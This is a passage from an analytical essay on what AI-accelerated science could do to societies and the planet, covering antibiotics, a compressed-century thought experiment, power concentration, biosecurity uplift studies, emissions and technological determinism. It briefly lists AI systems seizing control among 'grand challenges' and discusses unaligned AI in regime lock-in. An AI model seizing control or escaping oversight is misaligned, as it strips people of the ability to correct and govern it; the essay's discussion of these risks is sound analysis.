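Antibiotics are a good test of whether deployers' goals make a difference, because they are badly needed but earn little profit. Drug-resistant infections directly kill more than a million people a year. But new antibiotics sell poorly, because patients take them for only a few days and doctors hold them in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. Acemoglu reports that in the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, which have little evidence of benefit.

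AI can search for antibiotics when somebody asks it to. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on 2,335 molecules to predict whether a molecule would stop bacteria from growing. They used it to search a library of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates, and it picked out halicin, which researchers had investigated as a treatment for diabetes. Halicin cured mice of infections that were resistant to other drugs. In 2025 the same group used generative AI to design new molecules, two of which worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA.

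The group could have used similar software to look for cancer drugs, but it looked for antibiotics because its members wanted to and charities and government agencies were willing to pay. King's academic team similarly used his robot Eve to look for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases, and found that a compound once tested against cancer blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite. In both cases, the deployers' goals determined which question the AI was used to answer.

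Discovering a drug doesn't ensure that it reaches patients. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 but was bankrupt by April 2019, partly because the drug sold poorly. Maryn McKenna reported in *The antibiotic paradox* (2020) that developing an antibiotic costs about $1.5 billion, while the average one brings in about $46 million a year. At that rate, ten years of sales would recover less than a third of the cost.

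In principle, AI could help neglected fields by lowering costs, even if companies care only about profit. A drug with $60 million in expected sales isn't worth developing for $100 million but might be for $50 million. But for antibiotics, development costs would have to fall by more than two-thirds for a company to break even after ten years, before counting the cost of making and selling the drug. AI has mostly sped up the stages before human trials, and the trials are a large part of the cost. Cheaper discovery therefore helps people who already want to find new antibiotics, but for now it gives profit-seeking companies little reason to start looking.

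## What would very rapid discovery do to societies?

AI could speed up research enormously without speeding up decisions about what to do with the results. Voters, judges and ministers would still need time to understand a new technology, argue about it and make rules for it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse trace most of their worries about rapid progress to this mismatch.

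### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, starting in 1925. The first atomic explosion comes in early 1927, about eight months after the discovery of fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

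The danger comes from speeding up technology while people stay the same. If Kennedy also thought, talked and slept ten times faster, 31 hours would hold as much deliberation as 13 days did, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give a second version, in which technology advances at its real historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

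Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having time to deliberate had changed the outcome. He wrote that if the president and his advisers had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a course "quite different and filled with far more risks". Many of the advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites, and they took several days to settle on a naval blockade.

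But faster science probably wouldn't have shortened the crisis itself, because its length depended on how fast ships sail and governments negotiate. Leaders would have had less time to prepare for it. They had 17 years after Hiroshima to get used to nuclear weapons, and a tenfold acceleration would have cut that to 21 months. Elections wouldn't have sped up either, so each four-year presidential term would have spanned forty years' worth of technical change.

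AI might speed up deliberation as well, for instance by explaining new technologies or forecasting the effects of a law. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help, but they think human brains and institutional schedules will still limit its speed. If hospitals and factories take decades to adopt a discovery, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society will also have decades to argue about it. This is reassuring for technologies that matter only once millions of people use them, but much less so for weapons, which may matter as soon as a single army or terrorist group has them.

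### Is faster progress harder to govern?

Covid vaccines are a hopeful precedent for rapid discovery. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine. The FDA still set its own standards. In June it announced how effective a vaccine would have to be, and in October it asked for at least two months of follow-up on half the volunteers, although the White House had resisted this. Regulators kept monitoring the vaccines after authorisation, and in April 2021 they paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the United States after finding six cases of a rare type of blood clot among recipients of nearly seven million doses.

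The atomic bomb is a more worrying precedent. A working weapon came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and most members of Congress didn't know the project existed. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman started asking what the money was for, then stopped when the Secretary of War asked him to. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president and less than four months before Hiroshima. International rules took far longer than the weapon. An American plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority failed, and the first treaty restricting nuclear tests came in 1963.

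Both projects were extremely fast, so speed doesn't explain the difference. The FDA had regulated vaccines for decades, and the companies published their trial results. Nobody had governed a nuclear weapon before, and wartime secrecy excluded most of the people who might have tried. The claim that fast progress is harder to govern therefore seems too general. Speed probably does most harm when a discovery is unlike anything existing institutions deal with, or when its owners keep it secret.

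These are only two cases, and each was a single project with the highest priority. A compressed century would bring hundreds of discoveries at once. The FDA's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024. Ten times as many would mean about two approvals every working day, and officials couldn't give each one the attention they gave a covid vaccine.

### Which consequences come from speed?

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that could noticeably change how well the future goes, depending on how people handle them. Their list includes AI systems seizing control, the rights of AI systems that may be conscious, the ownership of resources in space, and most of the consequences below.

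Some of these consequences come from speed alone and would disappear if the same discoveries arrived over a century. Others depend on what people discover, at whatever pace, and still others on who controls the results.

| Consequence | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed decisions | Speed alone | Over a century there would be time to debate the same discoveries |
| Cures and longer lives | Content | A cure works however long it took to find |
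| Less poverty | Who holds the discoveries | Prices, patents and aid largely determine who can use them |
| More destructive weapons | Content | They are dangerous at any speed, though speed leaves less time to build defences |
| Concentrated political power | Who holds the discoveries | An advantage disappears if rivals have it too |
| Lock-in of values | Content and who holds it | It takes AI that stays loyal and an owner who wants permanence |
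| Disruption of shared knowledge | Content and speed | Persuasive AI can mislead at any pace, but rapid change makes claims harder to check |
| Loss of scientific jobs and skills | Content and speed | Automation removes the work, and speed leaves less time to retrain |

### Health, long life and poverty

Amodei expects AI-accelerated biology to end most infections and cancers, and he thinks it could cure most mental illness too. He defends his forecast of 150-year lifespans by pointing out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. However, much of that increase came from saving children, who then lived to an ordinary old age. Amodei accepts that another doubling would require slowing ageing itself. Some drugs have increased the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but nobody has shown that a drug does this in people.

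Amodei is less confident that the benefits will reach everyone. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He notes that health campaigns have already wiped out smallpox, and that some new technologies would be easier to distribute than today's treatments, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine or mosquitoes altered so that they can't carry the disease.

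The history of HIV treatment suggests that his guess is optimistic. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered one for $350. Even so, by the end of 2005 only about one in five people who needed treatment in low- and middle-income countries was getting it. Many more people were treated once the United States and other donors had paid for drugs and clinics on a large scale. Similarly, at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid vaccine, compared with more than 70% in rich ones.

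AI could make treatments cheaper and simpler to give, which would remove some of these obstacles. But discovering more drugs can't make donors pay or persuade frightened people to accept an injection. Amodei himself mentions corruption and distrust as reasons for doubt, and says that both AI companies and rich governments will have to make an effort.

Amodei's hopes for economic growth are higher still. Average output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 grows to about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level. The best record so far is about 10% a year, in the fastest-growing East Asian economies,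 which is half the rate he hopes for.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that abundance could make the world safer. People tend to spend more on avoiding disaster as they get richer, and rival countries have more reason to cooperate if cooperation would make them all rich. But if machines do most of the work, most income will go to whoever owns the machines and the land, unless governments redistribute it.

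### More destructive technologies

Between 1925 and the 1980s, the power of the world's explosives rose about ten-thousandfold, almost entirely because of nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect another century of progress, compressed into far less time, to bring engineered diseases, much larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of insect-sized armed drones. They calculate that enough of these drones for every person on Earth to have one would fit in a large aircraft hangar.

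In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries that AI might give many people who want to commit mass killing the ability to do it. He argues that motive and ability seldom go together now, because someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

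The evidence that AI could help novices make weapons is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. In one test, a model from 2025 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an international group of experts who warn that AI is reducing the expertise needed for misuse.

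In recent studies, AI helped novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an unusually large trial, in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in dangerous work. Access to AI did not significantly improve their success, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mentions modest gains in partial progress. For computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI-assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

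The need for physical skill therefore still seems to offer some protection, as it does against rapid progress in biology generally. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, far weaker than today's. Better evidence will be hard to get because laws and treaties limit what researchers can test, so they use harmless substitutes, and because companies and governments keep some results secret. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers use such different methods that outsiders can't easily compare their findings.

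Amodei thinks the best reason for optimism is that few people would attempt an attack. Even with help, an attack might take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because some terrorists are patient and one success could kill millions. AI can also help with defence by speeding up vaccines and detecting outbreaks earlier. But a disease spreads by itself, whereas governments have to organise the delivery of vaccines to huge numbers of people, so slow human institutions hinder defenders more than attackers.

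### Power for whoever controls the research

A company or government that controlled the best research systems would get each new discovery first and could decide whether to share it. It might use this lead to get further ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the point with two economies that follow the same path, one of them slightly ahead in time. Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader is always larger by the same ratio. Now suppose that growth itself keeps accelerating, so that the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), and that the leader is one unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is

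e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other at t = 1 and almost 150 times as large at t = 2, although the other is never more than one unit of time behind.

This depends on the lead lasting. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, partly thanks to spies, and rivals may copy AI discoveries faster than that. The most likely source of a runaway lead is AI that speeds up AI research, but that loop doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if it becomes strong enough, politics and regulation could slow the use of AI. And if growth eventually levels off, the laggard catches up. But a leader that expected to lose its advantage would have a reason to use it quickly.

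AI could also change politics within countries. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials who were willing to obey. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with an army of drones wouldn't face such a refusal and could survive with very few supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could make dictatorships more stable and coups in democracies easier.

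In his 2026 essay, Amodei considers the objections that nuclear weapons might deter a country from using AI to conquer others and that defenders could develop their own drones and cyberdefences. He replies that AI might find ways to disable nuclear forces, and that only someone with comparable AI could build the defences. He accepts that the first reply is speculative. The second is stronger, and it implies that much depends on several powers having advanced AI. But a balance of power between countries wouldn't protect citizens from their own government.

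Dario Amodei considers China's government the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips. This would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he has a commercial interest in the policy, though that doesn't make him wrong.

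### Could a regime last for ever?

Lock-in occurs when a technology, an institution or a set of values becomes very hard to change. Human regimes change partly because supporters lose faith and leaders die. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a government could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies. AI surveillance could identify opponents before they organised. Countries might also have AI enforce a treaty indefinitely, even after every signatory regretted it. The same tools could do good, for instance by making a ban on biological weapons enforceable.

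Enormous change could end in permanence if somebody won a decisive advantage during the upheaval and then used it to prevent further change. The weakest part of this argument is its reliance on loyal AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse say elsewhere in the same paper that there is no agreed way to align advanced AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. Until there is, a ruler who handed the state to AI would be taking a great risk. An AI with fixed values might also govern badly as conditions changed, which would tempt later leaders to modify it. Lock-in therefore seems less likely than concentrated power, but it would be much harder to reverse.

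### Can people still agree on what is true?

A society can't govern discoveries well if its members can't agree on the facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two opposite risks from AI. It could give anyone the equivalent of a large team of skilled lobbyists, which would help false ideas spread. Or people could become so suspicious of clever arguments that they ignore sound ones, including those for important discoveries. A compressed century would contain many discoveries as unsettling as evolution was, and people would have only a few years to absorb them.

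Early research on AI persuasion gives reasons for both hope and worry. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Making a model larger increased its persuasiveness only modestly, but special training increased it by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

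MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the overall effect on reasoning to be positive, partly because customers will prefer honest systems. This is plausible for somebody who wants medical advice, but less so in politics, where an organisation often pays for the AI that other people listen to.

### What happens to scientists?

There is very little good evidence on how AI affects scientists' jobs, especially since MIT disowned the paper on materials scientists.

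Amodei argues in his 2026 essay that automation often helps workers at first. If machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and they stay in demand until machines can do that too. In laboratory science, the remaining work might be substantial. King thinks people are still better than AI at handling physical experiments flexibly, recognising important questions and taking moral responsibility. If AI produced many more hypotheses, technicians and people who check results could have more work, even if theorists had less. Mathematicians have less protection, because computers can check many of their results.

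Faster change is harder to adapt to. If a century of progress were compressed into a decade, a five-year doctorate would span fifty years of ordinary progress, and the methods a student learned in the first year could be obsolete before graduation. Amodei fears that people who lose their jobs will find it harder than in the past to move into similar work, because AI will be learning that work too.

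Some scientists may keep doing research for pleasure. In his earlier essay, Amodei points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. That may well comfort somebody who loves mathematics, but they would still need an income.

The loss of training could do more lasting damage. Students learn to judge experiments partly by doing routine work, such as repeating a measurement until they understand why it keeps failing. If AI does that work, fewer people may develop the judgement to notice when AI is wrong. King warns that AI Scientists could automate error, and experienced people are one of the main safeguards against this.

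There is some early evidence from medicine that such skills can fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study did not assign AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the fall appeared within months, even though each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

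## What would it do to the planet?

King argues that science must become much more productive to deal with problems such as climate change, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. But AI uses electricity and water, and an economy that grows faster because of AI will probably use more energy too. Whether the planet benefits depends on how these effects compare with the savings from AI-accelerated science.

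### Electricity, carbon and water

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. According to its *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the global total. The central projection is 945 TWh in 2030 and 1,193 TWh in 2035. The 2035 projection is 942 TWh if people adopt AI slowly and 1,637 TWh if they adopt it very fast.

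Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 350 million tonnes for 2035. Emissions would roughly double while electricity use almost tripled, so the projection relies on each unit of electricity becoming about a third cleaner. Without that improvement, emissions would be nearer 520 million tonnes. Technology companies have signed contracts for renewable power equivalent to almost half of what data centres use, but some American developers plan to burn gas on site because they are tired of waiting for grid connections.

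These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, films and banking. Researchers at the United Nations University attribute a fifth of data centres' electricity use in 2025 to AI and expect that share to reach 40% in 2030, according to Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*.

Research probably accounts for a small part of AI's share. Even if OpenAI had spent $2,000 per problem on electricity for its August mathematical results, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, each problem would have used 20,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as two American homes use in a year. Attempting 4,000 problems at that rate would take less than 0.02% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. This estimate leaves out the electricity used to train the model. The IEA finds that reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy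 as a simple text query, although the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

Estimates of water use differ far more. The United Nations University researchers calculate that data centres consumed 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 and will consume 9.3 trillion in 2030. In 2025 the IEA put current consumption at about 560 billion litres a year, an eighth as much. The larger estimate is equivalent to ten litres per kilowatt-hour, much more than cooling the computers requires, so the gap probably comes from how each group counts water used in generating electricity. WaterWorld's *UN study raises alarm over AI's growing water and energy footprint* reports that the researchers complain that people discuss AI's carbon emissions and overlook its use of water and land. Global totals are a poor guide to the harm, because a data centre in a dry region competes with farms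 and households for water, while one beside a large river may do little damage.

Nobody seems to have measured the footprint of automated laboratories. Ordinary ones already use a lot of energy, mainly for ventilation, and a lot of plastic. In 2015 scientists at the University of Exeter estimated that the world's bioscience laboratories threw away 5.5 million tonnes of plastic a year. AI could reduce the number of experiments needed for each discovery, but laboratories might respond by running more experiments overall.

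### What AI could save

The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, about 4% of the 35,000 million tonnes that the world now emits by burning fuel. AI can save around 10% of the energy used for heating and air conditioning by controlling them better, and 5% to 10% of the energy a vehicle uses by improving routes and driving. It can also help oil and gas companies find methane leaks sooner.

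This estimate assumes widespread adoption, but the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure it. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many buildings and machines also lack the sensors and connections the software needs.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) give a much larger estimate in *Green and intelligent*. They concluded that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, in just three sectors. Nicholas Stern led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. He and his colleagues judged how AI might change the price, appeal and availability of cleaner products, then estimated each product's market share from how similar technologies had spread in the past.

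| Sector | Annual saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | AI gets up to 20% more power from the same solar and wind farms |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Alternative proteins take 18% to 50% of the market, instead of 8% to 14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | People share more journeys, and the electric share rises by 25 to 28 percentage points |

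Food accounts for almost all of the difference between the low and high totals. In the high case, alternative proteins replace half of all meat and dairy by 2035 and cost no more than the originals. That is hard to believe, because American sales of plant-based meat have been falling since about 2021.

The electricity figure also looks optimistic. AI can predict the wind and reduce the power that grid operators have to waste, but it can't make the wind blow harder. To gain 20% mainly by avoiding waste, operators would have to be wasting a sixth of what their wind and solar farms could produce, and most countries waste much less.

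Only part of these savings depends on faster science. Alternative proteins and cheaper batteries require discoveries, but the savings from electricity grids and shared cars depend mostly on people using software. Discoveries may matter more after 2035. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage.

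There is no good estimate of how much AI-designed materials could reduce emissions, and any reduction may take a long time. Chemists made the main discoveries behind lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s and 1980s, Sony began selling the batteries in 1991, and they became cheap enough for large numbers of electric cars only in the 2010s. Even if AI finds a much better battery material in 2027, the material may reduce emissions only slightly by 2035.

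### Which assumption decides the result?

In the IEA's central projection, data centres emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, while AI could save 1,400 million. If companies and households achieve only a share a of the possible savings, the net saving in millions of tonnes is

1,400a − 350

AI therefore breaks even if they achieve a quarter of the savings. An article by IEA staff in RiEnergia puts the footprint at about 500 million tonnes if AI spreads rapidly, which raises the break-even point to 36%. Stern and colleagues expect data centres to add between 0.4 and 1.6 billion tonnes, so by their own figures the break-even point is between 7% and 50%.

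This comparison overstates AI's emissions by attributing all data-centre emissions to it. If AI causes 40% of them, it breaks even at just 10% in the central projection. The comparison also leaves out two effects that could easily matter more.

One is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because greater efficiency has made it cheaper. Suppose driverless cars use 10% less energy per kilometre, but people find them so convenient that they give up trains and buses and travel 20% further by car. The cars then use 8% more energy. Stern and colleagues leave rebound out of their estimate and suggest that it could also help, for instance if AI frees up energy to run carbon-capture machines. That would happen only if somebody paid for the machines.

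The other is economic growth. Using modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the IEA estimates that AI could make the world economy 1.3% to 3.8% larger in 2035 than otherwise. That would raise energy demand by 6 to 19 exajoules, or 0.9% to 2.6%. The IEA thinks AI could also save about 14 exajoules if people used it widely. If the extra energy were as dirty as today's, it would add roughly 315 to 910 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

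| Assumptions for 2035 | Data centres (million tonnes) | Extra growth (million tonnes) | Share of possible savings needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection, no extra growth | 350 | 0 | 25% |
| Rapid spread of AI, no extra growth | 500 | 0 | 36% |
| Central projection, small boost to growth | 350 | 315 | 48% |
| Rapid spread of AI, large boost to growth | 500 | 910 | 101% |

The IEA warns against simply adding these effects together because some are much more uncertain than others, so the table is useful for testing assumptions but isn't a forecast. If AI adds little to growth, the result depends mainly on how widely people adopt its energy-saving uses. If it adds a lot, even full adoption doesn't quite offset the extra emissions, unless the extra energy is cleaner than today's.

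Even the best case in the table is a net saving of about 3% of today's emissions. The IEA concludes that energy policies and technologies will affect energy demand much more than faster growth from AI will. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article on the agency's latest outlook, that global emissions may have peaked in 2025 but the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

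### If growth were explosive

None of these estimates includes anything like a century of progress in a decade. The IEA's figures imply that each extra 1% of output brings about 0.7% more energy use. If that ratio held and output rose 3.5-fold, as that much progress would imply, the world would use about 2.4 times as much energy. Emissions per unit of energy would have to fall by almost 60% within the decade to keep total emissions level.

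Very fast science might allow such a fall by making clean energy extremely cheap, but it could also make fossil fuels cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists fracking and offshore drilling among the last century's advances, along with solar and nuclear power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid research to lead to explosive industrial growth as well. At some point, that growth would heat the planet even if nobody burned any carbon, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If nuclear or fusion plants supplied about 60 times as much energy as the world uses now, their heat would warm the Earth about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Energy use would reach that level after only about six doublings. Solar panels would add less heat, since much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

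### The same tool for oil and for geothermal heat

Geologists work out what lies underground from the echoes of vibrations and from drill samples. AI can interpret these data faster and suggest where to drill next. The results can raise or lower emissions, depending on what the geologists are looking for.

In 2019 Microsoft announced that its cloud and machine-learning tools could help ExxonMobil produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, the largest American oilfield. Burning that much oil would release roughly eight million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 4% of what the world's data centres emit. The net increase would be smaller, because other producers would sell somewhat less.

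Zanskar, an American start-up, uses AI to look for hot rock and water that could drive power stations. In 2025 it announced that it had found a commercially promising geothermal system in Nevada with no hot springs or other signs at the surface. Similar models can help engineers choose where to bury carbon dioxide or find copper for electric cars and power lines, though a new copper mine damages the land around it.

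The technology allows all these uses, so its effect on emissions depends largely on the goals of whoever pays for it. But oil companies have an advantage over geothermal start-ups, because they have collected underground data for decades and can spend far more on software. In 2020 Google said it would stop building custom AI tools for oil and gas extraction, while Microsoft and Amazon continued to serve the industry. Google's decision probably affected who sold the software more than how much oil was extracted.

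Stern and colleagues deliberately exclude AI's effects on high-emitting industries, and the IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes counts only reductions. So neither estimate of savings subtracts the emissions from any extra oil and gas that AI helps companies extract.

### Should AI be aligned with the Earth?

*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney et al., 2025) proposes that people should develop and use AI in ways that help keep the planet stable. A system that finds oil for an oil company is aligned by the usual standard, because it does what its user intends. Under Earth alignment, its effect on the climate would also count.

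To apply the principle, somebody has to decide what a stable planet requires. The best-known attempt is the planetary boundaries framework, which sets nine limits on things such as climate change, freshwater use and the loss of species. Its supporters calculate that humanity has crossed seven of them. But in a 2012 review for the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist argued that six of the nine have no global tipping point. If they are right, setting those six limits means weighing harms against benefits, and people will disagree about where the limits should be.

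An AI company also can't work out which requests to refuse from a limit on the world's total emissions. A geologist who wants help with underground data may be looking for oil or for somewhere to store carbon dioxide, and the software may not be able to distinguish the two. The principle seems more useful for deciding which projects companies and funders should support and what they should measure. Under it, AI companies would at least have to count the emissions that their AI helps customers produce.

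Critics also distrust the AI industry's climate promises. In a summary, illuminem warns that AI's climate benefits could turn out to be "an overhyped offset". Carbon offsets let a company keep polluting while it pays for cuts elsewhere, which may never happen. Similarly, data centres are producing emissions now, while most of the cuts expected from AI are still hypothetical.

### Cooling the planet on purpose

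Evans reports that the IEA still sees a way to limit warming to 1.5°C in 2100, but only after warming exceeds that level for decades and reaches 1.7°C. During those decades, governments might be tempted to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The idea is physically plausible, since particles from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

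AI could speed up research on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It could run fast approximations of climate models, or design particles that do less damage to the ozone layer. It can't settle what temperature the world should have, or who should compensate a country whose rains fail after the spraying begins. Stopping the spraying suddenly would also be dangerous, because most of the warming it had masked would return within a few years.

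Governments have barely begun to agree on rules for solar geoengineering. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to study it, but withdrew the proposal when countries couldn't agree. The following year Stardust, a private company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million. Researchers have estimated that a modest spraying programme would cost a few billion dollars a year at first. Many governments could afford that on their own, so the technology could be ready and in use by one country long before the others agreed that anyone should use it.

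## Is the course of technology already fixed?

If a single country can afford to cool the planet, one may eventually do it, whatever other governments want. Technological determinists similarly argue that somebody will develop almost any powerful technology that is possible and useful, so a company or government that holds back mostly affects who develops it first. If they are right, the goals of the organisations that deploy AI will matter much less in the long run than the examples of antibiotics and oil exploration suggest.

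### The determinist case

Karl Marx wrote that hand-mills produce a society of feudal lords and steam-mills one of industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner considered the two claims behind determinism separately. He thought that technologies arrive in a fixed sequence, so that steam power had to come after hand-mills and nuclear power after electricity.

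He offered three pieces of evidence for the sequence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead of its time; for example, nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from atoms. And scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades later. He also argued that there should be a sequence because an invention needs existing knowledge and industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-powered toy in Roman times, but a useful steam engine required accurately made iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit in the 18th century.

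Heilbroner was more cautious about how far technology shapes society. Factories need workers who keep to a schedule and managers who coordinate them, whoever owns the factories. But the Soviet Union had much the same machines as capitalist countries, so he thought Marx should have said that steam-mills produce industrial managers rather than capitalists. He recommended a "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences how people work but doesn't determine their politics.

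Later scholars complained that people used the term "technological determinism" for very different ideas. In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three. Some writers mean that a society has come to value efficiency so much that it no longer judges technology by anything else. Others mean that technology has unintended effects. A third group means that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future. Bimber thought only the third idea deserved the name, since a society can change its values, and technology can have unintended effects even if its course isn't fixed.

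The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that technological determinism is a matter of degree, and that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. People's choices are visible in a study of one machine over ten years, but comparing civilisations over a thousand years reveals patterns that nobody chose.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest recent case that the course of technology is fixed. The three are the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They say the "tech tree", in which each technology depends on earlier ones, is "discovered, not forged", and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses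 now.

They give three main reasons. Independent inventors keep making the same discoveries, societies that have never met develop the same technologies, and countries that reject a very useful technology fall behind those that adopt it. They conclude that AI will inevitably replace human workers instead of just helping them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a company could build enough robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

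Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their claim is therefore strongest for technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages and have no substitute.

### Five things that could be inevitable

Even for such a technology, "inevitable" could mean only that its arrival is certain, or that its date, design or effects are fixed too. The evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

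| What might be fixed | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Whether a technology ever appears | Well, if it gives its owners a large advantage; less well otherwise |
| When it appears | Poorly, since delays of decades are common |
| The order in which technologies appear | Partly, since some need others first but many don't |
| What form it takes | Partly, since some problems have one good solution and others have many |
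| What society does with it | Poorly, beyond some effects on how people work |

### How common is multiple discovery?

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each submitted designs for a telephone to the American patent office. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the method the industry still uses to extract aluminium.

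In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that enough researchers also have to be paying attention to the problem. He noted that this theory was itself a multiple discovery, because scholars had been rediscovering it for centuries. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made.

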